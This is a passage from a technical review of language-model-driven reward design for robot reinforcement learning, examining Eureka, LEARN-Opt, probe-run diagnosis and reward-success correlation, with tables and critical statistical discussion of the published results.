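5. It adds the selected function and its training statistics to the prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 revisions.
6. After five rounds, Eureka returns the overall best function.

Ma and colleagues repeated this search five times for each task, each time from a fresh start.

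Steps 3 and 4 distinguish the best function of the round from the best function so far. GPT-4 always revises the best function of the round, even if an earlier round produced a better one, so a bad round can set the search back. The best function so far is still saved for the final result. To save space, the prompt contains only the latest function and its statistics, so GPT-4 may repeat an edit that failed two rounds earlier.

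The selection is also noisy, because each function gets only one training run. Suppose all 16 functions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The highest score will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and Eureka will treat it as an improvement. The final function's score is more reliable, because it is the average of five training runs.

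### How faults appear in the lists

The next table is an illustration with invented numbers for the cabinet function, which rewards approaching the handle (`reach`) and penalizes large motor commands (`effort`). Each row describes a separate training run with a different fault.

| Fault | Average of the faulty term at four checkpoints | Task metric | Suggested edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: the constant in `reach` is 50 instead of 5 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Lower the constant so that the term varies at the starting distance |
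| Dominating: the weight on `effort` is 10 instead of 0.01 | −30, −6, −1, −0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Reduce the weight |
| Farmed: `reach` is as printed, but an open door ends the episode | 0.04, 0.30, 0.46, 0.49 | 0, 0.03, 0.01, 0 | Reward movement of the door, and pay less for holding the handle |

The dominating penalty looks harmless by the last checkpoint because the robot has learned to keep still. Its size shows only in the early values, so a model given just the final values will miss it.

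The farmed term is harder to recognise. A healthy run can look the same halfway through, since the robot has to reach the handle before it can pull. Farming becomes a more likely explanation if the term levels off and the task metric then stays near zero for a long time. Even then, the robot may never have come across the bonus for opening the door. The suggested edit helps in both cases. Wang and colleagues attach fixed thresholds to patterns like these instead of leaving the model to interpret them.

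### What GPT-4 did with the statistics

Ma and colleagues print several revisions alongside the lists of training statistics that led to them. In some, GPT-4 found the right reward term to change but wrongly described what its edit would do.

The best result came from the kettle task, in which the robot holds a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other and has to bring the spout to the bucket. Here the search started from the human-written reward. Its pouring term applied only when both hands were close to their handles, and equalled 0.5 − 2x, where x is the distance in metres between the spout and the bucket. The term was negative when x exceeded 0.25 metres, so the robot lost reward by bringing its hands into position. In the statistics, the pouring term stayed between −0.02 and 0.04 and the success rate was 0.00 at all ten checkpoints.

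GPT-4 changed the term to 5 × (1 − 2x), which is positive below 50 centimetres, and reduced the influence of the hand distances. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%. GPT-4 didn't follow the instruction to rewrite the entire function, since it kept all three terms and the condition on the hands.

In another task, one hand throws an object and the other catches it. The human-written reward was exp(−10d − 0.2θ), where d is the object's distance from its target in metres and θ is the angle between its orientation and the target's. The distance fell during training, but the angle stayed at about 2.2 radians. That is the average angle between two random orientations (π/2 + 2/π ≈ 2.21), so the robot had not learned to orient the object.

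GPT-4 responded to the flat list by writing that it would make the rotation term more sensitive. But in its new reward, exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ), rotation counts half as much as before. Success still rose from 33% to 64%. The task metric depends only on whether the object is within 3 centimetres of its target, so weakening the rotation term, rather than making it more sensitive, may well have helped.

In one reward for a running humanoid, the speed term came to dominate. The reward was the sum of exp(v) and exp(h), where v is forward speed in metres per second and h is torso height in metres. During training, the speed term grew from 1 to 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 replaced the terms with exp(v/5) and exp(h/10) and added an energy penalty. The first change brought the speed term down to a reasonable size, but the second made the height term, which already barely varied, vary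 even less. Raising the torso by a centimetre had added about 0.03 to the reward, and now added about 0.001. The task metric rose from 3.79 to 4.37, which could be chance.

These published examples all show improvements, so they don't indicate how often a revision makes matters worse.

### The ablation without reflection

To measure what the lists contribute, Ma and colleagues ran Eureka with feedback that contained only the task metric at each checkpoint. Eureka still selected the best function of each round and prompted GPT-4 to improve it, but the prompt no longer included how the separate terms had changed during training. Across the nine Isaac tasks, the average score relative to the human-written rewards fell by 28.6%. The drop was larger on tasks with many state variables, such as those with robot hands.

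Eureka averaged over the independent searches for this comparison, while its other experiments used the best search for each task. The average is the better choice because a single lucky search could hide the effect. The result is evidence that reflection helps, but it also implies that much of Eureka's performance comes from generating many functions and building on the best one.

Ma and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5. Scores dropped but still matched or exceeded those of the human-written rewards on most Isaac tasks.

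### A person's comments instead of statistics

Training statistics don't capture some aims, such as a natural way of running. To correct a humanoid runner's gait, Ma and colleagues replaced the statistics with a person's plain-language comments. They also generated one reward function per round instead of 16, so the search had no alternatives to choose from and depended entirely on the comments.

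The person made four comments over five versions, the first three about the gait and the fourth about the code. While trying to stop the robot from hopping, GPT-4 had dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person asked for it back. GPT-4 restored the penalty but not a separate reward for height, which it had dropped in the same revision.

A term can also disappear during the automatic search, because GPT-4 rewrites the whole function in every round. It then disappears from the statistics too, so the next prompt doesn't include it anywhere.

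The 20 students who compared the two runners hadn't worked on the project and saw the videos in random order. Their preference is good evidence that one gait looked better than the other, but weaker evidence for the method, since the study compared only two policies.

### Faults that the statistics don't reveal

A term with the wrong sign can produce a list that looks right. If the cabinet function's `reach` term lacks its minus sign, its list rises smoothly from 6 to 74 as the robot moves from half a metre away to a metre away. Because the term is named `reach`, the rise looks like the robot getting closer. Training pushes up whatever the code rewards, so a rising list shows only that the agent can influence the term. The fault has to be found from the task metric, but a metric that stays at zero could mean either that a term is reversed or that the task is just hard to learn.

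Reversed penalties are even harder to notice. GPT-4's spin penalty is close to zero both when the object spins slowly and when it spins much too fast, so the list would show values near zero even if the robot had not learned to avoid spinning the object too fast.

The lists also record only what the code puts in the dictionary. In the revised kettle function, GPT-4 multiplied the pouring term by 5 when computing the total but returned it without that factor. In the throwing task, the dictionary held the raw distance and angle, not the reward calculated from them. A model that compares these numbers may misjudge which term dominates.

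Averaging also hides differences between robots. Eureka averages over thousands of simulated robots, so a grasp term of 0.3 could mean that 30% of the robots always hold the object or that all of them hold it 30% of the time. If one robot in a hundred finds an exploit worth 50 per step, the average rises by 0.5, which looks like ordinary progress. The maximum in the feedback doesn't help, because it appears to be the highest average, not the highest value for any robot. For the hand in the first table, the feedback gives a maximum of 0.36 for the rotation term. The policy repeatedly reached its targets, where the term is close to 1 if the signs of the quaternions agree, so the highest value for a single robot should have been well above 0.36.

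The humanoid's speed term shows how far an average can be from typical behaviour. The task metric, forward speed, ended at about 3.7 metres per second. A robot running steadily at that speed would earn exp(3.7), or about 40, per step, but the speed term averaged 204. Most of that reward therefore probably came from brief moments of much higher speed.

Faults that the task metric doesn't measure pass through the whole search, as with DrEureka's four-legged robot that dragged its hip along the floor.

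All of this feedback takes a lot of compute to produce. One Eureka search trains up to 80 policies. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, but only because the simulator ran on the GPUs and the tasks trained quickly. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes an approach that needs less compute, in which the language model rewrites the robot's control code after every attempt, without reinforcement learning. By the paper's own account, this gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale training. CARD's ranking of stored episodes also saves training runs. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, overstates this saving when it describes CARD as needing no training runs per iteration.

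### LEARN-Opt: a search that writes its own metric

Eureka's search can't start until someone writes a task metric. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that asks language models to write the metric as well as the reward function. LEARN-Opt receives a plain-language description of the robot and the task, but no source code.

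After the first batch of reward functions has gone through training, LEARN-Opt builds its judges:

1. A planning model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a measurement, such as average forward speed.
2. A coding model turns the proposal into a program that calculates the measurement from recorded episodes.
3. The coding model writes a second program that ranks the reward functions by the result.
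4. LEARN-Opt repeats these steps to get three independent judges, and the reward function with the most votes goes into the next round.

The judges are ordinary programs, so they take almost no compute to run in later rounds. Cardenoso and Caarls also used 150 stored sets of results to test how often the judges chose the same function as a human-written metric. Agreement rose as the number of judges increased from one to three, improved little with more judges, and fell when each judge used more measurements.

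In the main experiment, LEARN-Opt and Eureka each ran ten times on five tasks, with the small model GPT-4.1 nano. A third version used LEARN-Opt's search with a human-written metric. Each final reward function was then used to train policies with four new random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices in training). Each cell in the table gives the average over the ten searches, then the best of the ten.

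| Task and measurement | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with human metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole: angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 / 4.52 | 5.59 / 3.40 | 6.88 / 3.38 |
| Hover: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.46 / 0.37 |
| Four-legged run: speed | 7.04 | 5.55 / 7.82 | 5.30 / 8.07 | 7.01 / 7.49 |
| Humanoid run: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 / 5.90 | 4.46 / 5.42 | 4.53 / 5.14 |
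| Open a cabinet: share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.52 | 0.16 / 0.54 |

All 15 averages are worse than the simulator's original reward, but 12 of the 15 best results are better. A single search usually fails to match the original reward, but a set of ten usually includes one that beats it, so Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that automated reward design needs several runs. They also tried LEARN-Opt with several other models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and almost all of them did worse than the original reward on average, so the small model isn't the only cause of the poor averages.

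This is consistent with Eureka's success against human experts, because Ma and colleagues' headline results use the best of five searches. If one search in five beats the original reward, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten searches it is 89%. Someone who runs Eureka once should therefore expect worse results than the headline ones.

The advice to run several searches is a problem for LEARN-Opt because Cardenoso and Caarls used human-written metrics to find the best of the ten functions, and the system is meant to work without such metrics. LEARN-Opt's own judges choose among functions within a search, but the experiment didn't test whether they could also pick the best search. The reported best results are also somewhat optimistic, because Cardenoso and Caarls used the same four seeds to select each winner and to score it.

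A human-written metric helped most on the hovering and four-legged tasks. For the four-legged robot, it raised the average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and reduced the standard deviation between searches from 2.50 to 0.41. The generated metrics therefore work, but less reliably than human-written ones.

LEARN-Opt also tended to overfit to the single seed used for all training during the search. On the cabinet task, its best result was 0.82 with that seed but 0.52 with new ones. This matters if the user plans to reuse the reward function, but not if they only want the trained policy.

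### Reflection methods from 2026

Lee and colleagues argue that numbers alone aren't enough to tell failures apart, because a robot that throws a package and one that pushes it may have similar statistics. In their system, Reward Design Agent, a vision-language model splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the package and standing behind it, and writes a reward term for each. After training, it scores each policy on every subtask from 0 to 1, using videos, and explains the scores. A summary of recurring failures then guides the next revision.

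Eureka and the new system both used GPT-5 and had the same computing budget. On 12 robot-arm tasks, both did much better than the human-written rewards, and only the new system plugged in a charger. On four humanoid tasks, the two had similar success rates, but the new system more closely followed the instructions about how to do the task. GPT-4.1 judged the instruction-following from videos, so both the system and its evaluation could miss a fault that vision-language models tend to overlook.

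*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers a broader test. It rebuilt published methods in one framework and tested 30 design choices by adding them to Eureka, CARD and Reward Design Agent. Only four clearly helped:

- giving the model a summary of the feedback;
- showing it the last four rounds instead of one;
- ranking functions by task success;
- keeping the checkpoint at which the policy earned the most of its own generated reward.

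The second result suggests that Eureka's one-round memory was a weakness. *MLREF* addresses it by showing the model both the best result so far and the latest one. It also forbids the model from writing code while analysing them.

Extra rounds helped less and less, probably because most generated functions are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. After trying 24 configurations on four tasks, the paper added a few simple design choices to Reward Design Agent. Among other changes, the new version keeps the best function until another beats it, and gives the vision-language model numerical states as well as images. It scored 0.21 higher than the original system on the four tasks. Across 21 tasks, it ranked second among the methods compared, although its search never used the task metric. The same method with the benchmark's own reward as the ranking signal came first.

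Eureka's numerical reflection still serves as a baseline. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) rebuilt it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which compares the candidates' reward-term statistics and task results before it writes the next round. To match the training budget of the other methods, this version generates only two functions in each of two rounds. If one function in five is good, a round of two has a 36% chance of containing a good one, while a round of 16 has a 97% chance. A search this small therefore depends on the newer model writing good functions much more often.

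## Diagnosing faults from a short training run

Reward reflection leaves the language model to work out what went wrong. Wang and colleagues tested telling it the fault directly. They trained a policy briefly with each new reward function (a probe run), compared the policy's success rate and average reward with fixed thresholds to identify the fault, and gave the model the fault's name along with the numbers.

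On some grid tasks, reward functions revised using a diagnosis from a short training run did much better than first attempts. But using a general list of common faults, or choosing among three independent functions, produced much of the same gain. On running tasks, the method gave false warnings.

### From probe run to named fault

For a grid task, the procedure is:

1. The model writes a reward function.
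2. The pipeline trains a new policy with it for 500 episodes.
3. If the policy succeeds in at least 95% of attempts, the pipeline goes to step 6.
4. Otherwise, it compares the success rate and the mean reward per episode with its thresholds.
5. The model receives its previous code, the results, any warnings and a standing list of common faults. It writes a revision, which goes back to step 2.
6. After a success or a third revision, the pipeline discards the probe policy and trains a new one for 3,000 episodes.

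A run can use up to four reward functions but only three probe runs, so the third revision goes into full training untested, even if it is worse than the function it replaced. The same can happen in CARD.

The pipeline can give three warnings:

| Warning | Mean reward | Success rate | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Above 0.5 | Below 20% | None |
| Weak shaping | Below 0.1 | Below 10% | None |
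| Plateau | Any | Between 10% and 70% | Over 1,000 episodes, with improvement below 5 points |

The plateau warning can't appear after a 500-episode probe. The farming warning makes sense only if the mean reward includes the shaping. Reaching the goal gives at most 1, so without shaping, an agent that succeeds less than 20% of the time would average below 0.2.

The next table applies the rules to invented probe results on DoorKey. In the first four rows, the agent can earn each bonus only once per episode.

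| What the agent does in every episode | Mean reward | Success | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never finds the key | 0 | 0% | Weak shaping |
| Picks up the key for 0.2, then gets stuck | 0.20 | 0% | None |
| Also opens the door for 0.25, then gets stuck | 0.45 | 0% | None |
| Does the same, but with bonuses of 0.3 each | 0.60 | 0% | Farming |
| Walks in circles, with 100 forward steps at 0.02 | 2.00 | 0% | Farming |

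The rules detect the agent that walks in circles but can miss one that gets stuck halfway. They also produce a farming warning in the fourth row, although the agent there can't collect anything twice. A bonus of 0.3 is within the prompt's recommended range, so this false alarm could easily occur in practice.

### The DoorKey run from 29% to 99%

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with the DoorKey-8×8 run whose first function paid the agent for holding the key:

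| Version | Training episodes | Success | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 500 | 29% | One-time bonuses for the key and door, and 0.01 per step for carrying the key |
| First revision | 500 | 67% | Removes the repeated bonus and adds one for getting further right than before |
| Second revision | 500 | 78% | Raises the door bonus to 0.3, tracks progress by room and penalises standing still |
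| Final function | 3,000 | 99% | Last round of revision |

The final policy trained for six times as long as the probe policies, so some of the rise from 78% to 99% may come from extra training.

None of these probes should have triggered a warning under the published thresholds. The first success rate, 29%, was already too high to trigger the farming and weak-shaping warnings, and the probes were too short to trigger the plateau warning. Wang and colleagues state that the pipeline uses no other trigger values, so the model must have worked from the code, the numbers and the standing list of faults.

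That list could account for the first revision, which avoided per-step bonuses and tracked progress by position, since the list includes instructions to do both. It also includes warnings that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small and that MiniGrid's action numbers don't represent directions. The showcase run is therefore an example of what a general list can do, not of diagnosis from a probe.

### Results by task

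The main results compare agents trained with no shaping, with the model's first function, with a refined function, or with shaping written by a person. Each figure is the average success rate over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs. Reacher and FetchReach are robot-arm tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, and the other tasks take place on grids.

| Task | No shaping | First function | Refined | Human-written |
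|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
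| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

Refinement helped most on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the first reward functions worked only some of the time. On the hardest grids, no kind of shaping helped much. On FourRooms, refinement recovered about half of what the first functions had lost.

LavaGap is not in the table because two sets of published figures conflict. Both give 64.4% without shaping. In one set, the first reward functions lowered this to 38.2%, and refinement brought it back up only to 54.4%. In the other, the first functions gave 64.3%, and refinement raised this to 88.8%. Smaller reruns averaged 82% and 93%, closer to the second set. The harm from shaping is therefore less certain on LavaGap than on FourRooms.

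Wang and colleagues tested 12 main comparisons for statistical significance, correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. Nine were significant, including those between refined and first reward functions on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. The other three were all on running and hopping tasks. The researchers hadn't registered the 12 comparisons in advance with an outside body.

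The KeyCorridor results also varied widely between runs. One run reached only 19% and another 50%, so the other eight must have averaged almost 100%. Reruns of the standard procedure for other experiments, with at most five runs each, averaged 40%, 53%, 55% and 71%. All four are well below the headline average of 86.7%, which is probably somewhat high by chance.

### What the controls take away from the diagnosis

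Refinement gives the model another attempt, more training data, a list of faults and sometimes a named diagnosis. Wang and colleagues ran controls to separate the effects of these. One gave the model only the numbers and asked for a better function. Another added the standing list of faults but no diagnosis. A third, best of three, generated three independent functions, gave each a probe run and used the one that did best.

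| Procedure | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 58.3% | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| First function, 4,500 training episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% | not given |
| Revision from numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Revision from numbers and fault list | 87.6% | 70.7% | not tested |
| Best of three | 92.3% | 60.1% | 24.3% |
| Full refinement | 97.6% | 86.7% | 24.3% |

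Longer training doesn't explain the DoorKey result. A refined function uses up to 4,500 episodes, including the probes, but training with the first function for 4,500 episodes made no difference on DoorKey. The extra training helped on KeyCorridor, but the result was still well below what refinement achieved.

Letting the model try again isn't enough either. When it received only the numbers, its revised functions did worse than its first ones on KeyCorridor and UnlockPickup, and on KeyCorridor they did about as well as no shaping at all. The numbers don't show what to change, so the model may replace parts that were working.

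Adding the fault list recovered most of the loss. Full refinement still had higher averages than the list alone, by 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but both differences could be chance. Nearly all of the DoorKey gap comes from one run that reached 1% with the list alone, while the other nine averaged about 97%. The corresponding run with the diagnosis reached 100%. The diagnosis may have prevented that failure, but one run is not enough to show it.

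The best-of-three result is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. Suppose every function either works perfectly or fails completely, and the probe always picks one that works if there is one. With a 58.3% chance for each function on DoorKey, the chance that at least one of three works is

1 − (1 − 0.583)³ ≈ 93%

and the observed average was 92.3%. For KeyCorridor, the same calculation gives 67%, compared with 60.1% observed. Selection therefore achieves much of the gain without the model learning anything from its failures. The differences between best of three and full refinement were not statistically clear on any of the three tasks.

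### Matched prompts and newer models

The prompts for first and refined functions also contained different information. The prompt for revisions warned about mistakes with action numbers and repeated bonuses, which the compact prompt for first functions did not rule out. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the full environment description and the advice in both prompts. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, with ten pairs of runs for each model and task.

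None of the six contrasts between first and refined functions remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the refined functions' advantage in the main results may therefore have come from better instructions. With the full prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's first functions averaged 79.2% on DoorKey and its refined ones 94.6%. On KeyCorridor, the first functions averaged 52.1% and the refined ones 46.5%, so refinement gave no visible benefit there.

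Some of these contrasts had little chance of showing an effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first functions already averaged 99.5% on DoorKey, which left almost nothing to improve. On KeyCorridor, noise could easily have hidden a moderate benefit from refinement. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 40 points, ten pairs can detect only an average difference of at least about 29 points, even before the correction.

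The last control was a small population search, similar to Eureka's method but with far fewer functions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two functions, and the pipeline ran a 375-episode probe of each. The pipeline then selected the better function and asked for two revisions based on the probe numbers, without a diagnosis. It probed the revisions too, then fully trained a policy with the best function. The search used four model requests and 4,500 episodes, the same as the maximum for refinement.

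| Task | Refinement with diagnosis | Population search |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 94.6% | 98.4% |
| KeyCorridor | 46.5% | 61.7% |

The population search had the higher average on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically clear. Revising from the numbers seems less risky when the pipeline can choose among several results, including the original functions, than when the model revises one function at a time, as it did in the earlier numbers-only control.

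Published systems show a similar pattern on robot tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six existing methods with equal training budgets. REvolve, which also keeps a population of reward functions instead of a single best one, was the strongest on three of four benchmarks. None of the other five consistently beat the rest.

### Testing the individual warnings

Wang and colleagues also removed each warning in turn to see which ones mattered. Each average in the next table comes from only three runs.

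| Version | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 93% | 71% |
| Without the farming warning | 95% | 100% |
| Without the weak-shaping warning | 64% | 100% |
| Without the plateau warning | 97% | 18% |

The result without the farming warning looks like evidence that the warning does harm, and Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms are the cause. False alarms are plausible on KeyCorridor, where the agent has to pass several milestones before it succeeds. Three one-time bonuses of 0.2 add up to 0.6, which is enough to trigger the warning while the agent is making real progress.

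But three runs are too few to establish much, as the last row shows. The plateau warning can't appear after 500 episodes, so removing it changed nothing in the procedure, yet the KeyCorridor average fell by 53 points. Chance could therefore also cause a rise of 29 points. The drop on DoorKey without the weak-shaping warning is similarly uncertain.

Changing the thresholds led to the same problem. With the farming threshold at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, success was 80%, 94% and 99% on DoorKey, but 74%, 53% and 48% on KeyCorridor. Lowering the plateau threshold again had no effect on the procedure, yet success on KeyCorridor rose from 53% to 100%. The opposite trends are therefore weak evidence that each task needs its own farming threshold, and the experiment doesn't identify a good value for any threshold.

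Longer probes may be a safer improvement. The average success rate over DoorKey-8×8, KeyCorridor and LavaGap was 62% with probes of 300 episodes, 78% with 500 and 96% with 800. KeyCorridor improved most, from 40% at 500 episodes to 100% at 800. There were again only three runs per task and length, but the improvement makes sense, because after a short probe the agent hasn't had time to learn and its success rate can be near zero whether the reward is useful or useless.

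### How much depends on which function the model wrote

When a policy fails, the reward function may be bad, or training may have been unlucky. Wang and colleagues separated the two by training policies with every combination of five generated functions and five random seeds, 25 runs per task. They estimated the variance due to the function as

σ²(function) = (MS(function) − MS(error)) / 5

MS(function) is the variance between the functions' average scores multiplied by five, the number of seeds. MS(error) measures the variation that remains after accounting for the average effect of each function and each seed. A similar formula gives the variance due to the seed.

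Suppose three functions succeed every time and two never do. The variance between their averages is 0.3, so MS(function) is 1.5. The seeds make no difference, so MS(error) is 0 and the estimate is 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. All the variance comes from which function the model wrote.

On DoorKey-8×8, the reward function accounted for 96% of the variance (95% interval 66.4% to 100%) and the seed for none (0% to 13.4%). The interval for the function is wide because the experiment included only five functions, but even at its lower end, the function explains most of the variance. If one function fails on DoorKey, writing another is therefore a better use of time than training again with the first.

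The results were less clear on the other tasks. On KeyCorridor, the reward function accounted for 50% of the variance, with an interval from 0% to 90%. Nearly all of the rest was residual variation, which includes cases where a function works with some seeds and not with others. On Reacher, the reward function accounted for 19%, with an interval from 0% to 70%. A failed probe on these tasks is weaker evidence against the reward function, since the same function might succeed in another run.

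*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a round of Eureka that produced eight reward functions from the same prompt for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the checks before training, but the policies trained with them had success rates from 0% to 89%. Only one policy was trained per function, so we can't tell how much of this variation came from the functions and how much from the random seeds.

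The large share on DoorKey supports any method that replaces bad reward functions, whether by diagnosis or by selection.

### False alarms on running tasks

The farming warning depends on a success rate, but some tasks don't define success. The simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper earn reward for moving forward and have no finish to reach, so the code records success as false in every episode. With a mean reward of around 2,000 and no recorded successes, they met the condition for the warning every time, however well the robot moved.

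The model responded by removing useful shaping terms. Wang and colleagues found the cause and replaced the success-based warnings with two that compare the average return in the first and second halves of the probe. One reports a decline if the second half is below 90% of the first, and the other reports stagnation if the two differ by less than 5%. The new prompt leaves out the meaningless success rate and suggests small bonuses for speed and stability. The next table gives average returns:

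| Procedure | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1,864 | 453 |
| First function | 2,190 | 485 |
| Refined with false farming warnings | 2,040 | 525 |
| Refined with return-based warnings | 2,215 | 472 |
| No shaping, 1,600 training episodes | not given | 882 |

The false warnings disappeared, but performance didn't clearly improve. On Hopper, the average was slightly higher with the false warnings than with the new ones. The differences are small relative to the spread between runs, and the return-based results come from six runs instead of ten. Training longer without any shaping helped Hopper much more. The 1,600 episodes in the last row match the total that the original refinement used, including its probes. Hopper's main problem was therefore too little training, which diagnosing the reward couldn't fix.

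The new rules give wrong results when returns are negative, as they can be early in training. If the average return improved from −100 to −95, the pipeline would report a decline, because −95 is below −90, which is 90% of the first value. The stagnation warning could never appear, because its threshold would be negative and the size of a change is never less than zero. Dividing the change by the absolute value of the first half's return would avoid both errors.

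A faulty success measure can also let a bad policy pass. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested two scripted humanoid policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place on a benchmark's walking and crawling tasks. They earned about as much of the benchmark's reward as the best trained policies, so they would pass a probe that used that reward to measure success.

### Correlation between reward and success

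A probe run can also show how closely the reward tracks success across individual episodes, which comparing two averages can't. Two Stanford students measured this in a course project with GPT-4o. For each trained policy, they calculated the Pearson correlation between an episode's total reward and its outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The experiments used two tasks for a simulated robot arm. In FetchSlide, the arm pushes an object so that it slides to a target, and in FetchPickAndPlace, it grasps an object and moves it to a target. The experiments compared a single GPT-4o reward function with one refined in the style of Eureka. They also tested several ways to make training safer or less prone to exploits.

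| Task | Reward or training method | Correlation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | First function | 0.28 | 14% |
| Slide | Refined function | 0.87 | 64% |
| Pick and place | First function | 0.88 | 37% |
| Pick and place | Refined function | 0.96 | 52% |
| Pick and place | Lowest of three generated rewards at each step | 0.97 | 4% |
| Pick and place | Added penalties for forceful or jerky movement | 0.99 | 3% |
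| Pick and place | Policy kept close to one trained on the sparse reward | 0.72 | 93% |

On FetchSlide, correlation and success rose together. GPT-4o's first function gave a reward equal to minus the distance to the target, less a small penalty for large motor commands. It had no success bonus. If an object has to stop within 5 centimetres of the target, stopping at 4 centimetres gives −0.04 and stopping at 6 gives −0.06. The correlation is low because a success and a near miss get almost the same reward.

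Apart from the small penalty, the reward is highest exactly at the target, so a policy that maximised it would solve the task despite the low correlation. A success bonus would raise the correlation immediately, because successful episodes would earn more by definition. The rise from 0.28 to 0.87 alone therefore doesn't show that the refined reward was easier to learn from, though the higher success rate suggests it was.

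The cases with 3% and 4% success show why a high correlation isn't enough. Suppose a policy succeeds in 3 of 100 episodes, and the reward is 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The correlation is 1, but the reward gives the agent no guidance in the other 97 episodes. Penalties can cause a similar problem if they discourage the movements needed to grasp an object. The reward still ranks successes above failures, but the agent seldom succeeds.

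The policy with the lowest correlation on the grasping task had the highest success rate, 93%. Ranking functions or training methods by correlation alone would have put it last. Its correlation may be low partly because it failed in so few episodes that ordinary variation among the successes had more effect on the result.

This was a small project, with two simulated tasks and one reported result for each combination of task and method. The results don't include the spread between repeated training runs, so differences such as that between 37% and 52% success may be due to chance. The result with 0.99 correlation and 3% success is more useful, because it shows that a near-perfect correlation doesn't guarantee a high success rate.

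A correlation also depends on the episodes used to calculate it. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which studies agents that carry out tasks on websites, collects episodes from partly trained policies, so they include both successes and failures. It then uses several measures:

- the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure;
- a correlation based on ranks, which a few extreme rewards can't dominate;
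- the gap between predicted progress and the actual chance of success;
- the rate at which episodes with high progress scores still fail.

Unlike the trajectory alignment coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues, these measures don't need a person to rank the episodes, only a reliable record of success. For the third measure, if the scores are well calibrated, about 70% of episodes that score 0.7 should succeed. The fourth measure comes closest to testing for farming, since an agent that farms a progress reward scores high and still fails. It can also detect a few such episodes in a probe run whose average reward is too low to trigger a warning.
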